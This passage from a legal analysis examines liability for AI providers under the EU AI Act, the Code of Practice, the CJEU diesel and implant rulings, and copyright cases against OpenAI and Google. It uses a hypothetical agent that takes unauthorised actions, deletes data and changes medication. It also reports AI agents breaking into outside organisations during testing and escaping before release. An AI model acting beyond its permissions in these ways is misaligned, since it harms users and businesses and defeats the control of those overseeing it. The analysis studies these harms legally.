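National courts apply these tests, but EU law can require them to allow a claim. The strongest authority for claimants is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), case C-100/21. A man had bought a used diesel car whose software reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather, which raised its nitrogen oxide emissions. EU law bans such software, with narrow exceptions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the view that the ban did not protect a buyer's freedom to decide how to spend his money.

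The Court of Justice of the EU agreed that the ban serves the environment, but it read the ban together with the rules on approving types of vehicle. Those rules require manufacturers to supply each car with a certificate stating that the car complies with EU law. The Court held that the certificate creates a direct link between manufacturer and buyer. If the car turns out to contain a banned device, the buyer may be unable to register or resell it. The rules therefore protect individual buyers too, and member states must give them a right to compensation for damage the device causes. Member states set the details in national law, but they may not make adequate compensation practically impossible.

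The Court of Justice of the EU had been more reserved six years earlier, in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, known as Schmitt (C-219/15). Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants that their French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the private body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. TÜV had visited the factory eight times in ten years, always with notice, and had never inspected the business records or had the implants examined.

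The Court of Justice of the EU said that the directive on medical devices aimed to protect patients. But a directive that aims to protect people does not necessarily give them a right to damages, especially if it contains no express rule to that effect. National law therefore determined when TÜV was liable, but it must not make claims based on EU law excessively difficult to pursue or treat them worse than similar domestic claims.

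Schmitt did not stop national courts from allowing claims that EU law does not require. Germany's Federal Court dismissed Ms Schmitt's own claim in 2017, but in 2020 it held in another implant case that the certification rules do protect patients for the purposes of section 823(2). A provider that cites Schmitt therefore shows only that EU law may not require a claim, and the German court could still find one in German law.

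Bauermeister and Schwamberger (2025) note in *Private Enforcement im Digitalen Binnenmarkt* that the contrast between the two rulings has caused uncertainty. Sierek, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for private law in Hamburg, offers a way to reconcile them in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis*. In his reading, the protective aim in Mercedes-Benz established only that the manufacturer owed the buyer a duty, while the right to damages came from the need to make EU law effective.

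Sierek concludes that EU law will usually require a private claim in two situations. One is where a law creates duties between private parties, as in Mercedes-Benz. The other is where authorities alone cannot detect enough breaches. He draws this from two older cases, Courage (2001), on competition law, and Muñoz (2002), in which a fruit trader wanted to enforce EU labelling rules against a competitor.

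### Whether Article 55 protects individuals

One argument for reading Article 55 as a protective statute is that the systemic risks it covers include harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 56 of the EU AI Act also requires the AI Office and the Board to aim to ensure that codes take account of the interests of "affected persons". German lawyers generally treat product safety rules as protective statutes, so a court that considers Article 55 a product safety rule would have a precedent to follow.

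Another argument for private claims is that they could improve enforcement. The AI Office has few staff, and people who suffer damage may notice failures that it misses. But they would struggle to discover that a company had skipped a test, which is the kind of breach Article 55 mainly concerns.

However, the duties in Article 55 are owed to the public and the AI Office. The provider assesses risks "at Union level" and reports incidents to the authorities. It gives users nothing like the certificate that came with the Mercedes, and the Commission does not approve models before release. A user of the agent in the example probably does not know that a Model Report exists, so the direct link on which the Court relied is missing.

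A provider could also argue that Article 88 of the Act rules out private claims, because it gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and private claims would have 27 court systems enforcing it too. The better reading is that "exclusive" divides work between the Commission and national authorities. In competition law, courts have long awarded damages for infringements that the Commission also punishes.

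German-language writers tend to favour allowing claims, though they have written more about high-risk systems than about models. According to Sierek, most regard Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent to the businesses that use them, as a protective statute. Several go further and would treat a rule as protective whenever EU law requires private enforcement, without applying the usual German test. Sierek rejects both positions.

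He mainly objects that liability would have no clear limit. A provider that carelessly broke Article 13 would owe money to an unpredictable number of strangers for purely financial losses, and the text contains no sign that the legislature wanted this. He also fears that companies facing vague duties and many lawsuits would give up lawful products. In his view, a contract claim by the business that uses the system usually satisfies EU law.

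The objection is at least as strong for Article 55, because thousands of products can depend on one model. Suppose a signatory skipped its tests for cyber offence, and its agents then shut down the payment systems of 50,000 shops, each of which lost €4,000. If Article 55 protected the shops' income, the signatory would owe €200 million in damages for one negligent omission, on top of any fine. German courts have usually treated liability on that scale as a reason not to allow such claims, at least where the only damage is financial, though some people would see it as an excellent reason for providers to run the tests.

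Sierek's examples of provisions whose breach should lead to private damages include Article 53 but not Article 55, though the list is only illustrative. Article 53 is the easier case in one respect, because it requires providers to inform the companies that build on their models. If a provider concealed from a small firm that its model sometimes ignores permissions, the firm would be the party the duty is meant to serve. But the firm would normally also have a contract with the provider, so it might not need section 823(2).

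A court can decide separately whom each duty in Article 55 protects. The duties to reduce risks and secure the model could well protect life, health and perhaps property against large-scale harm, while the duty to document tests protects nobody in particular. This reading fits the text best. It would give a claim to a patient injured when a provider's unsecured model disabled a hospital, but probably not to the home user, whose injury came from a small fault that is unlikely to be a systemic risk.

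### The shop's lost sales

The shop's claim is harder to prove than the home user's because, even if Article 55 protects individuals, the shop must show that it protects them against lost income.

In a German case from December 2014, an excavator on a lorry had struck a motorway bridge because its arm was not properly lowered, and the authorities closed the road. The operator of a service area sued for the customers it lost. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim because the traffic rules in question did not protect the financial interests of businesses along the road. The shop's lost orders resemble the service area's lost customers, and the definition of systemic risk does not mention a trader's profits.

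The shop could reply that the buyers in the diesel cases also suffered only financial loss. After the Mercedes-Benz ruling, the Federal Court accepted in June 2023 that the vehicle rules protect buyers against such loss. But the compensation covers only the fall in the car's value, and the court capped it at 15% of the price. If the shop paid €1,200 a year for the agent, the same method would yield at most €180. That would compensate the shop for buying a worse agent than it was promised, but not for the €200,000 in lost sales.

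The company does not appear to have broken Article 55. The shop's claim under the Act therefore probably fails in Germany and the Netherlands, whichever view of protective statutes prevails, which leaves the shop with a claim under its contract.

### Proving a breach

If a court does treat part of Article 55 as protective, the claimant must still prove that the provider breached that part. The provider will offer its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complied.

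Articles 53(4) and 55(2) do not limit a provider's reliance on a code to its dealings with the Commission, although only the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories use. A civil judge should therefore consider a signatory's adherence to the code, but may find it unconvincing as evidence of compliance.

The lack of a presumption of conformity matters less to a signatory in these claims than it does before the AI Office, because the claimant must prove the breach anyway. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the provider wins even without the presumption. The presumption that comes with following a harmonised standard would help mainly when the claimant has some evidence, such as an expert's opinion that the provider's tests were inadequate. That evidence would then also have to be strong enough to rebut the presumption.

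German procedure gives a signatory another reason to keep good records. A claimant without access to a company's internal information may make a plausible allegation, and the company must then explain what it did, not merely deny the allegation. A signatory can use its Model Report to do this, while a company without records might lose on a point it could have won.

A claimant also has to show that the breach of the Act caused the damage, which can be difficult when the breach is a failure to report on time. Suppose the company should have reported the home user's injury by 23 March 2027 but waited until 23 May, and the agent changed another user's medication on 10 May. The second user would have to show that a timely report would have led somebody to fix or withdraw the agent within seven weeks. She would do better to argue that the company should have warned her itself.

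A provider might deny fault by arguing that it could not have known it was breaking the law, because the Commission had found the Code adequate. Volkswagen made a similar argument before the Court of Justice of the EU in *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025). It said its mistake about the law had been unavoidable, since the German vehicle authority would have approved its software if asked. The Court held that neither an actual approval nor a hypothetical one relieves a manufacturer of its duty to compensate the buyer.

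The adequacy assessment is weaker support than Volkswagen's approval would have been, because the Commission assessed the Code's text, not any company's model. But the ruling depends on the buyer's right to compensation under EU law. If Article 55 creates no such right and a claim exists only under German law, German courts have more freedom to accept an honest mistake as an excuse.

### What a Commission decision proves

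A claimant would have a much stronger case if the Commission had already found an infringement. In competition law, national courts may not contradict such a decision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains a similar rule. The AI Act has no such rule, and a provider could argue that the legislature left it out deliberately.

The argument is unlikely to help a provider much. Only the EU courts can declare a Commission decision invalid. Before the competition rule was in legislation, the Court of Justice held in Masterfoods (C-344/98, 2000) that national courts must avoid conflicting with Commission decisions because they owe the EU institutions sincere cooperation. The same duty applies under the AI Act. A judge who doubted an infringement decision would probably have to wait for the provider's appeal to be decided or refer the question to the Court of Justice.

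A claimant who relies on a binding decision must still prove loss and causation. In Otis (C-199/11, 2012), the Commission sued members of a lift cartel it had fined, because it had bought lifts for its own buildings. The national court had to accept that the cartel existed, but it decided for itself whether the Commission had suffered a loss and whether the cartel had caused it.

| Act of the Commission | What it concerns | Likely use in a damages case |
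|---|---|---|
| Adequacy assessment | The Code as a text | Shows that the Code's methods suit Articles 53 and 55, but not that a company applied them properly |
| Opening of proceedings | A suspicion against one provider | Proves nothing, though a court may wait for the outcome |
| Decision making a provider's commitments binding | Future safeguards for one model | Shows what the provider could have done, but normally contains no finding of infringement |
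| Decision finding an infringement | One provider's past conduct | Establishes the breach, and a finding of negligence would be strong evidence of fault |

If the Commission proceeds against OpenAI and Anthropic, claimants who wait for the outcome could run out of time to sue. German claims normally expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the damage and who was responsible, which for the home user and the shop means 31 December 2030. The Commission could still be imposing fines years later. EU competition law pauses the limitation period for private claims while an authority investigates, but the AI Act has no such rule.

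### Collective claims

Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), which lets certain organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers. This could matter for losses that few people would go to court over alone, such as €200 of lost data. Article 110 has applied since August 2026 and makes no exception for general-purpose models.

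Only "qualified entities" designated by a member state can bring these actions. Most are consumer associations, but public bodies can also qualify. To sue in another country, an organisation must be non-profit, be independent of commercial interests and have worked publicly on consumer protection for at least 12 months.

Such an organisation can ask for an injunction, for redress such as compensation or repair, or for both. An injunction could be the more useful remedy against a provider, because the organisation only has to show an infringement that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. It does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the provider was at fault. Good faith would be no defence in such a case, so following the Code would help the provider only as evidence that it complied with the Act.

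For compensation, however, the directive supplies a procedure but no new right to damages, so a consumer association that sues over Article 55 faces the same dispute about protective statutes as an individual. The Product Liability Directive is also on the directive's list, and a collective claim for a defective product avoids that dispute. For the roughly 1,200 users a year whose data the agent destroys, such a claim would be worth about €240,000 a year.

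The shop is not a consumer under the directive, but national law may still let it take part in a collective action. Germany's law on collective actions treats a business as a consumer if it has fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Dutch law lets foundations represent businesses. In both countries the shop would still need a legal basis for recovering its lost sales.

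Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), a press release by the claimant's lawyers, announced four collective actions on 5 February 2025, three days after the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect. They were the first collective actions to cite the Act. The claimant, SOMI, is a Dutch non-profit foundation that, according to MediaLaws' *TikTok and X faces class action suit*, may bring cross-border actions for consumers. SOMI also relies on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

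The AI Act argument described in the press release is that TikTok's recommendation system breaks the ban on manipulative AI. It does not involve Articles 53 and 55. The claims are for €500 to €2,000 for each of about 20 million TikTok users in Germany, and €750 to €1,000 for each of about 11 million users of X. If every user joined and won, TikTok would owe between €10 billion and €40 billion.

One of the actions has already failed at first instance. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), a law firm note, reports that the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a data protection claim against X on 30 April 2026. SOMI can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. German law requires the consumers' claims to be essentially of the same kind, because an administrator later pays out the money without examining each person's harm. The court held that distress over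 lost control of data varies too much from person to person, and it refused to award everyone a minimum sum.

An action over the agent would meet the same obstacle for injuries, since users' medical costs differ. Claims for lost data might be easier if each user could prove the cost of restoring it with an invoice. Organisations may in any case prefer to sue in the Netherlands. In October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal allowed collective claims for non-material damage under the GDPR in a case against TikTok. CMS's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirms the Netherlands as a key jurisdiction* describes the ruling as making it easier to bring such claims against technology companies. No representative action against a model provider for breaking Article 53 or 55 is known so far.

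## Copyright claims against providers that follow the Code

Rights-holders can sue under copyright law without proving a breach of the AI Act. Two signatories of the Code have already faced such claims. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, and a Hungarian publisher's case against Google is awaiting judgment at the Court of Justice.

### The five measures of the Copyright chapter

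Training a model usually involves copying works into a dataset and processing them. Doing this without a licence is generally illegal in the EU unless an exception applies (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The main exception, in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, allows copying for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. The exception covers only works that the company can lawfully access, and copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights.

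The Copyright chapter helps providers show that they have the copyright policy Article 53 of the AI Act requires. A signatory commits to:

- set out its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it;
- crawl only content it can lawfully access, which means respecting paywalls and avoiding websites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers;
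- obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs;
- build in appropriate and proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and forbid infringing uses in its terms;
- name a contact point for rights-holders, and handle their complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

A signatory can follow the Code's copyright chapter and still copy a work unlawfully. The measures on access and opt-outs apply only to web crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, so they don't cover a dataset it bought. A robots.txt file also applies only to the website that posts it. If a songwriter blocks crawlers from her own site but a fan has posted her lyrics on a site without a block, a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file can still collect them. The chapter leaves owners free to reserve their rights in other appropriate ways, so a court could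 recognise an opt-out that the crawler never read.

The chapter states that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights", and it leaves the interpretation of that law to the courts.

Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google signed the Code while expressing concern about "departures from EU copyright law". Rights-holders complained that the Code's copyright chapter gave them too few ways to opt out. Both objections could be valid, since the chapter asks for output safeguards that copyright law does not prescribe, but may recognise fewer kinds of opt-out than a court would.

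### Song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because their prompts produced them.

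The court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The models had memorised the lyrics, and because simple prompts could retrieve them, the court held that the models contained copies.

The exception for text and data mining did not cover these copies. In the court's view, it allows a company to copy works to analyse them, for instance when assembling a dataset, but retaining a whole lyric in a model goes beyond analysis. On this reasoning, the exception would not apply even if the songwriter had not opted out.

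The outputs were separate infringements, and the court held OpenAI responsible for them. The company had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them, while users had only asked for the lyrics. A court could therefore reach a different result if a user gets around a filter with an elaborate prompt.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and to pay damages. It dismissed only GEMA's claim that falsely attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which could be appealed. No higher court is known to have decided the case.

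The Code played no visible part in the outcome. GEMA sued eight months before the Code came out, over models OpenAI had already released. But the court's reasoning would also apply to a model that had memorised the lyrics, even if a signatory had trained it in full compliance with the Code's copyright chapter.

The same court confirmed its approach on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American music-generation company that has not signed the Code. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court found four kinds of infringement involving six songs: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court compared memorisation to an MP3 file, which also stores a song imperfectly. Suno must pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026).

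Suno had also taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, so the court found that it lacked lawful access to them. A signatory that followed the chapter's rule on access would have avoided this finding, but not the one on memorisation.

Other lawyers dispute that models copy what they learn. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, that training as such is not copying because it records statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. An English court took a similar view of the trained model in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The argument is persuasive for the vast majority of works, which a model cannot reproduce, but much weaker for a lyric that a model outputs nearly word for word.

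### News articles in Like Company v Google

Like Company runs Hungarian news websites that earn money from advertising. It claims that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. The claim is based on the press publishers' right, which is related to copyright and covers online use of news publications. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's one example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini added a pool, its dimensions and public criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article.

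A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the Court heard the case in March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges are now deliberating and do not have to follow his opinion.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that Advocate General Szpunar considers the two questions about training hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the articles at issue. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally allows companies to use protected works for training. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he cautions that some of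 his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

His view helps signatories that honour opt-outs, because it supports their right to use everything else. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Munich rulings, because a company can lawfully copy a million songs to analyse them and still infringe copyright in the few that its model memorises. At the hearing, Google's lawyer accepted that nobody can completely rule out memorisation but said there was no evidence of it in this case, Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported.

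Szpunar's main advice concerns chatbots that retrieve web articles while answering a question. Anyone may repeat the facts in a news story. In his view, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording and form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that Gemini's dolphin summary probably doesn't meet this test, so Google could win the case even if the Court adopts everything Szpunar proposes.

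Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their sites open implicitly agree to this use. He reasoned that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that this undermines Szpunar's assumption that publishers can bargain from a strong position. The Copyright chapter only partly addresses the risk to search visibility. It encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure an opt-out from training does not hurt a site's place in search results, but it does not commit them to this.

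The part of the opinion most useful to signatories is Szpunar's test for when a chatbot provider is responsible for infringing uses. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Schrepel notes that, in Szpunar's view, Google seems to have appropriate measures. If the Court agrees with the test, good filters could protect a provider from liability for the occasional infringing answer they miss, but they would not help a company whose selling point was that its chatbot could summarise articles behind paywalls.

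The judgment may turn out to be narrower. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the Court to be cautious because the facts of the case are unclear.

### What opt-outs and filters change

Honouring opt-outs and respecting access barriers can prevent infringement, because the exception for text and data mining requires both. These measures come closer than any others in the Code to providing a legal defence. But the exception protects the copies a company makes for analysis, and under the Munich rulings it does not extend to works that the model memorises.

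A filter can stop a memorised lyric from reaching users, but it doesn't remove the lyric from the model, and the Munich court treats that copy as an infringement. Each lyric that gets past the filter is a further infringement, unless a court relieves the provider of responsibility on the ground Szpunar proposes.

Damages depend partly on fault. Under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, an infringer owes damages if it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. Following the Copyright chapter is some evidence that a provider had no such grounds. This is unlikely to be enough in Germany, where courts expect a company that acts in a legally uncertain area to bear the risk of being wrong. The Munich rulings have also made it harder to plead ignorance. Even if an infringer is blameless, a German court can order it to pay the licence fee it saved.

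Filtering is more likely to reduce the amount owed. Suppose users of the agent in the example ask for song lyrics in 1% of its 20 million monthly sessions, and a filter stops 99.5% of the infringing answers. About 1,000 get through each month instead of 200,000. If a licence would have cost €0.02 for each answer and €50,000 a year for the copies in the model, the company would owe about €50,240 a year with the filter and €98,000 without it. Most of the remaining amount is for lyrics the model has memorised. The company could reduce memorisation only by changing how it trains the model, for example by removing duplicate lyrics from the data.

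An injunction does not require fault, so a court can order a provider to stop infringing even if it followed the Code. The provider's care matters more after the injunction, because German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each violation, but only if the company is to blame. If a single lyric gets through, a provider with a well-tested filter can better argue that it was not at fault.

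Removing a lyric from the model itself may require expensive retraining. The 2004 directive allows member states to let an infringer pay compensation instead if it was not at fault, removal would cause it disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably satisfy the copyright owner. A signatory's records could help it show that it was not at fault, especially if it did not know about the memorisation.

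The contact point for complaints can help or hurt a provider. Removing a lyric within days of a complaint limits the damage and shows good faith, but ignoring the complaint creates proof that the provider knew about the alleged infringement.

### How far this carries over to safety claims

Copyright cases are a better guide to the home user's defective-product claim than to a negligence claim, because neither copyright infringement nor a product defect depends on carelessness. A provider can therefore follow the Code diligently and still lose either kind of case. In a negligence case, that diligence helps determine whether the provider is liable.

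Copyright claims are also easier to prove than safety claims. GEMA could type in a prompt and compare the answer with the original, and it did not have to show that anyone had been injured. The home user may need the company's own records to prove her case, so the documents a provider keeps under the Code matter more in safety cases.

The copyright exception for text and data mining lets a company that respects opt-outs copy works it would otherwise need permission to use. Safety law has no equivalent rule that allows a company to injure users if it has tested its agent.

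Szpunar's test of credible and effective countermeasures has more in common with negligence, because it depends on how well a safeguard works. The company in the example would do badly under it, because it left out confirmation prompts it knew were effective.

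## Whether the law should reward adherence with less liability

Following the Code gives a provider no defence to a claim for a defective product, and in a negligence case it is only evidence. Legislators could change this if they wanted more companies to follow the Code. They have four main options:

- adherence has no effect, so a court looks only at what the provider actually did;
- adherence is evidence of care, as it can be in negligence cases today;
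- adherence creates a rebuttable presumption of care, so the court assumes that the provider was careful until the claimant proves otherwise;
- adherence is a full compliance defence, so the provider is not liable even if the claimant can prove carelessness.

A member state could adopt any of these in its negligence law. Only the EU could add a compliance defence to the Product Liability Directive, because member states are not allowed to make the directive's rules less strict.

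American law already treats compliance as a complete defence to some claims. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain data breach claims if they reasonably follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, even a voluntary one. In Riegel v Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient's claims that its design was unsafe.

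### The AI Liability Directive

The EU has tried once to link compliance with the AI Act to fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove without changing what counts as negligence.

Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk AI systems, mainly those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. A court could order a company to hand over relevant evidence it had refused to provide, as long as the claim was plausible. If the company defied the order during a lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

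Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
3. The output had caused the damage.

The claimant had to prove the first and third conditions, although a defendant's refusal to obey a disclosure order could establish the breach. A company could trigger the presumption by letting its system operate outside its permitted limits, but not merely by failing to file a document with an authority. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

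The proposal mildly rewarded compliance. A claimant could use the presumption against the provider of a high-risk system only by showing a breach of certain AI Act requirements, and the court had to take the provider's risk management into account. This included decisions "to adopt or not to adopt" safeguards, so a record of rejecting a cheap one could count against the provider. The proposal also rewarded openness, because the presumption would not apply if the provider showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link.

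This scheme barely addressed general-purpose models. Noto La Diega and Bezerra point out that the Commission published the proposal two months before ChatGPT came out. *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the bill, records that the Commission updated the text in July 2024 to match the final AI Act, and that a study for the Parliament that September recommended a wider scope. The updated articles, in a Council of the EU document, still did not mention general-purpose models or Article 55. An agent built on such a model would have counted as an AI system. But unless it was high-risk, the disclosure rule would not have applied, and a court could have presumed causation only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

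The directive would therefore have done little for either claimant in the example. An agent for files and calendars is probably not high-risk. The home user can already obtain documents under the Product Liability Directive. Causation is also not especially hard to prove, because the company's own tests show that confirmation prompts would have stopped most unauthorised actions. The shop's main problem in Germany is that negligence law does not cover its lost sales, and the proposal left that question to national law.

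It also excluded cases in which a person acts on an AI system's advice, so it would probably not have helped the Danish man who says he lost his home after following ChatGPT's advice. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises this exclusion because people often rely heavily on automated recommendations, but adds that courts might have read it narrowly.

### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

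The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but says the proposal was already in trouble.

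The Parliament could not agree either. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the file, warned of a "Wild West". *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that his own centre-right group nevertheless joined the liberals and the right-wing Patriots in rejecting the proposal in the internal market committee. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Voss had argued companies would benefit from a common approach to 27 different liability laws. The benefit would have been limited, because the proposal harmonised only some rules of proof and companies would still have needed lawyers who knew each country's law.

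The Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In December, the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly against suing the Commission over the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025) explains in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right firmly opposed suing and that progressive members gave up to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

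### The Parliament's split in October 2026

The European Parliament debated the subject again in plenary on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during testing. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, said withdrawing the directive had been a mistake and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, Stanciuc reports.

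Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, and accused the other side of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" among national governments. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

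Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. As the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei has pointed out, fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims. But van Sparrentak's comparison is also incomplete, since the Product Liability Directive already treats software that injures a consumer much like a charger that does. The larger gaps are harm to businesses and harm from agents that escape before release. Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members were worried that European businesses lack full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

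Reviving the 2022 text would only partly fill these gaps. A company harmed by an escaped agent might benefit from the presumption of causation, because it could hardly know what went wrong inside the laboratory. But it could not use the disclosure rule unless the agent was high-risk.

Some support for liability comes from outside the left. In the debate, Voss called for an international inspection regime with mandatory testing, incident notification and liability requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. None of these proposals, as reported, would reduce liability for companies that follow the Code.

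### When liability and regulation each prevent too little harm

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both safety rules and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators lack perfect information about risks, while companies may escape liability because nobody sues them or because they cannot pay for all the harm.

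The example shows how liability alone can fail. The narrower confirmation prompts, which cover only health entries and permanent deletions, would prevent €36,000 of harm a month, half of it from injuries, and would cost the company €10,000 a month in engineering. If every victim recovered the full loss, adding the prompts would save the company money. But if nobody sued over €200 of lost data and only half of the injured people sued, the prompts would save the company only €9,000 a month in compensation, so it would leave them out.

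The same problem arises with much larger risks, when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. A company with assets of €30 billion can lose no more than that, whether its model causes €30 billion of damage or €300 billion, so liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the additional €270 billion.

Suppose there are safety rules but no liability. A regulator that does not know about the narrower prompts can either require a prompt for every change, which costs €260,000 a month to prevent €36,000 of harm, or require no prompts. The company has the data to find a better option but would earn nothing by looking for it.

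Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), names four factors that decide which tool works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors favour regulation of systemic risks, because the damage from a single disaster could exceed any company's assets. They mostly favour liability for faults like the agent's, which the company understands far better than the AI Office does. The exception is small losses that nobody sues over, though collective actions could help.

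Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, examine another weakness of negligence law. A company that cannot predict what a court will consider careful may do too little, hoping to escape liability, or too much, to be safe. They argue that a safety rule can correct this inefficiency, and that the rule should demand less when liability also applies than it would alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a paper of the same title, later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

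This result is a serious problem for a full compliance defence. If the Code sets only a minimum and relies on liability to encourage further precautions, the defence would remove that incentive. Legislators who want such a defence should make the Code stricter first. However, these models are theoretical and do not show how strongly AI companies respond to the threat of lawsuits.

### Arguments for a reward

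Lower liability might persuade more companies to sign the code. A signatory's records can now help the people who sue it, so a company's lawyers may well advise against signing. A presumption of care would offset this disadvantage.

But most leading Western developers signed without any promise of reduced liability. Meta is the main company that might sign in return for one, and every existing signatory would benefit too. The law could encourage honest testing with a narrower rule that a risk estimate in a Model Report is not in itself an admission of fault. Claimants could still use the facts in the report, so the home user would lose little.

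Legal certainty is a better argument for rewarding adherence, and Kolstad and colleagues' work gives it some support. A company that knows what the law requires can plan its tests, buy insurance and set its prices. However, a reward can only be as certain as the Code. Since many measures require an "appropriate" or "state of the art" method, the parties would still argue about whether the company had used one, but as a question of adherence instead of care.

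The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would have protected developers from certain lawsuits over AI tools that professionals such as doctors use for their clients, if the developers published documentation about their models. This condition is easier to check, because a court can readily see whether a document exists. But documentation alone does not make a product safe, and the home user was using the agent directly, without a professional such as a doctor.

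Supporters can also argue that judges should not second-guess experts, because a judge sees one injured person in hindsight, while the Code's drafters considered many risks and the cost of reducing them. The Supreme Court reasoned partly this way in Riegel, noting that the American regulator spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for a device of this kind.

The comparison does not favour AI providers, because the Commission does not approve individual models. The company also decided for itself whether its agent should ask before changing a medication schedule, so a judge who disagreed would be second-guessing the company, not the experts who drafted the Code.

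### Arguments against a reward

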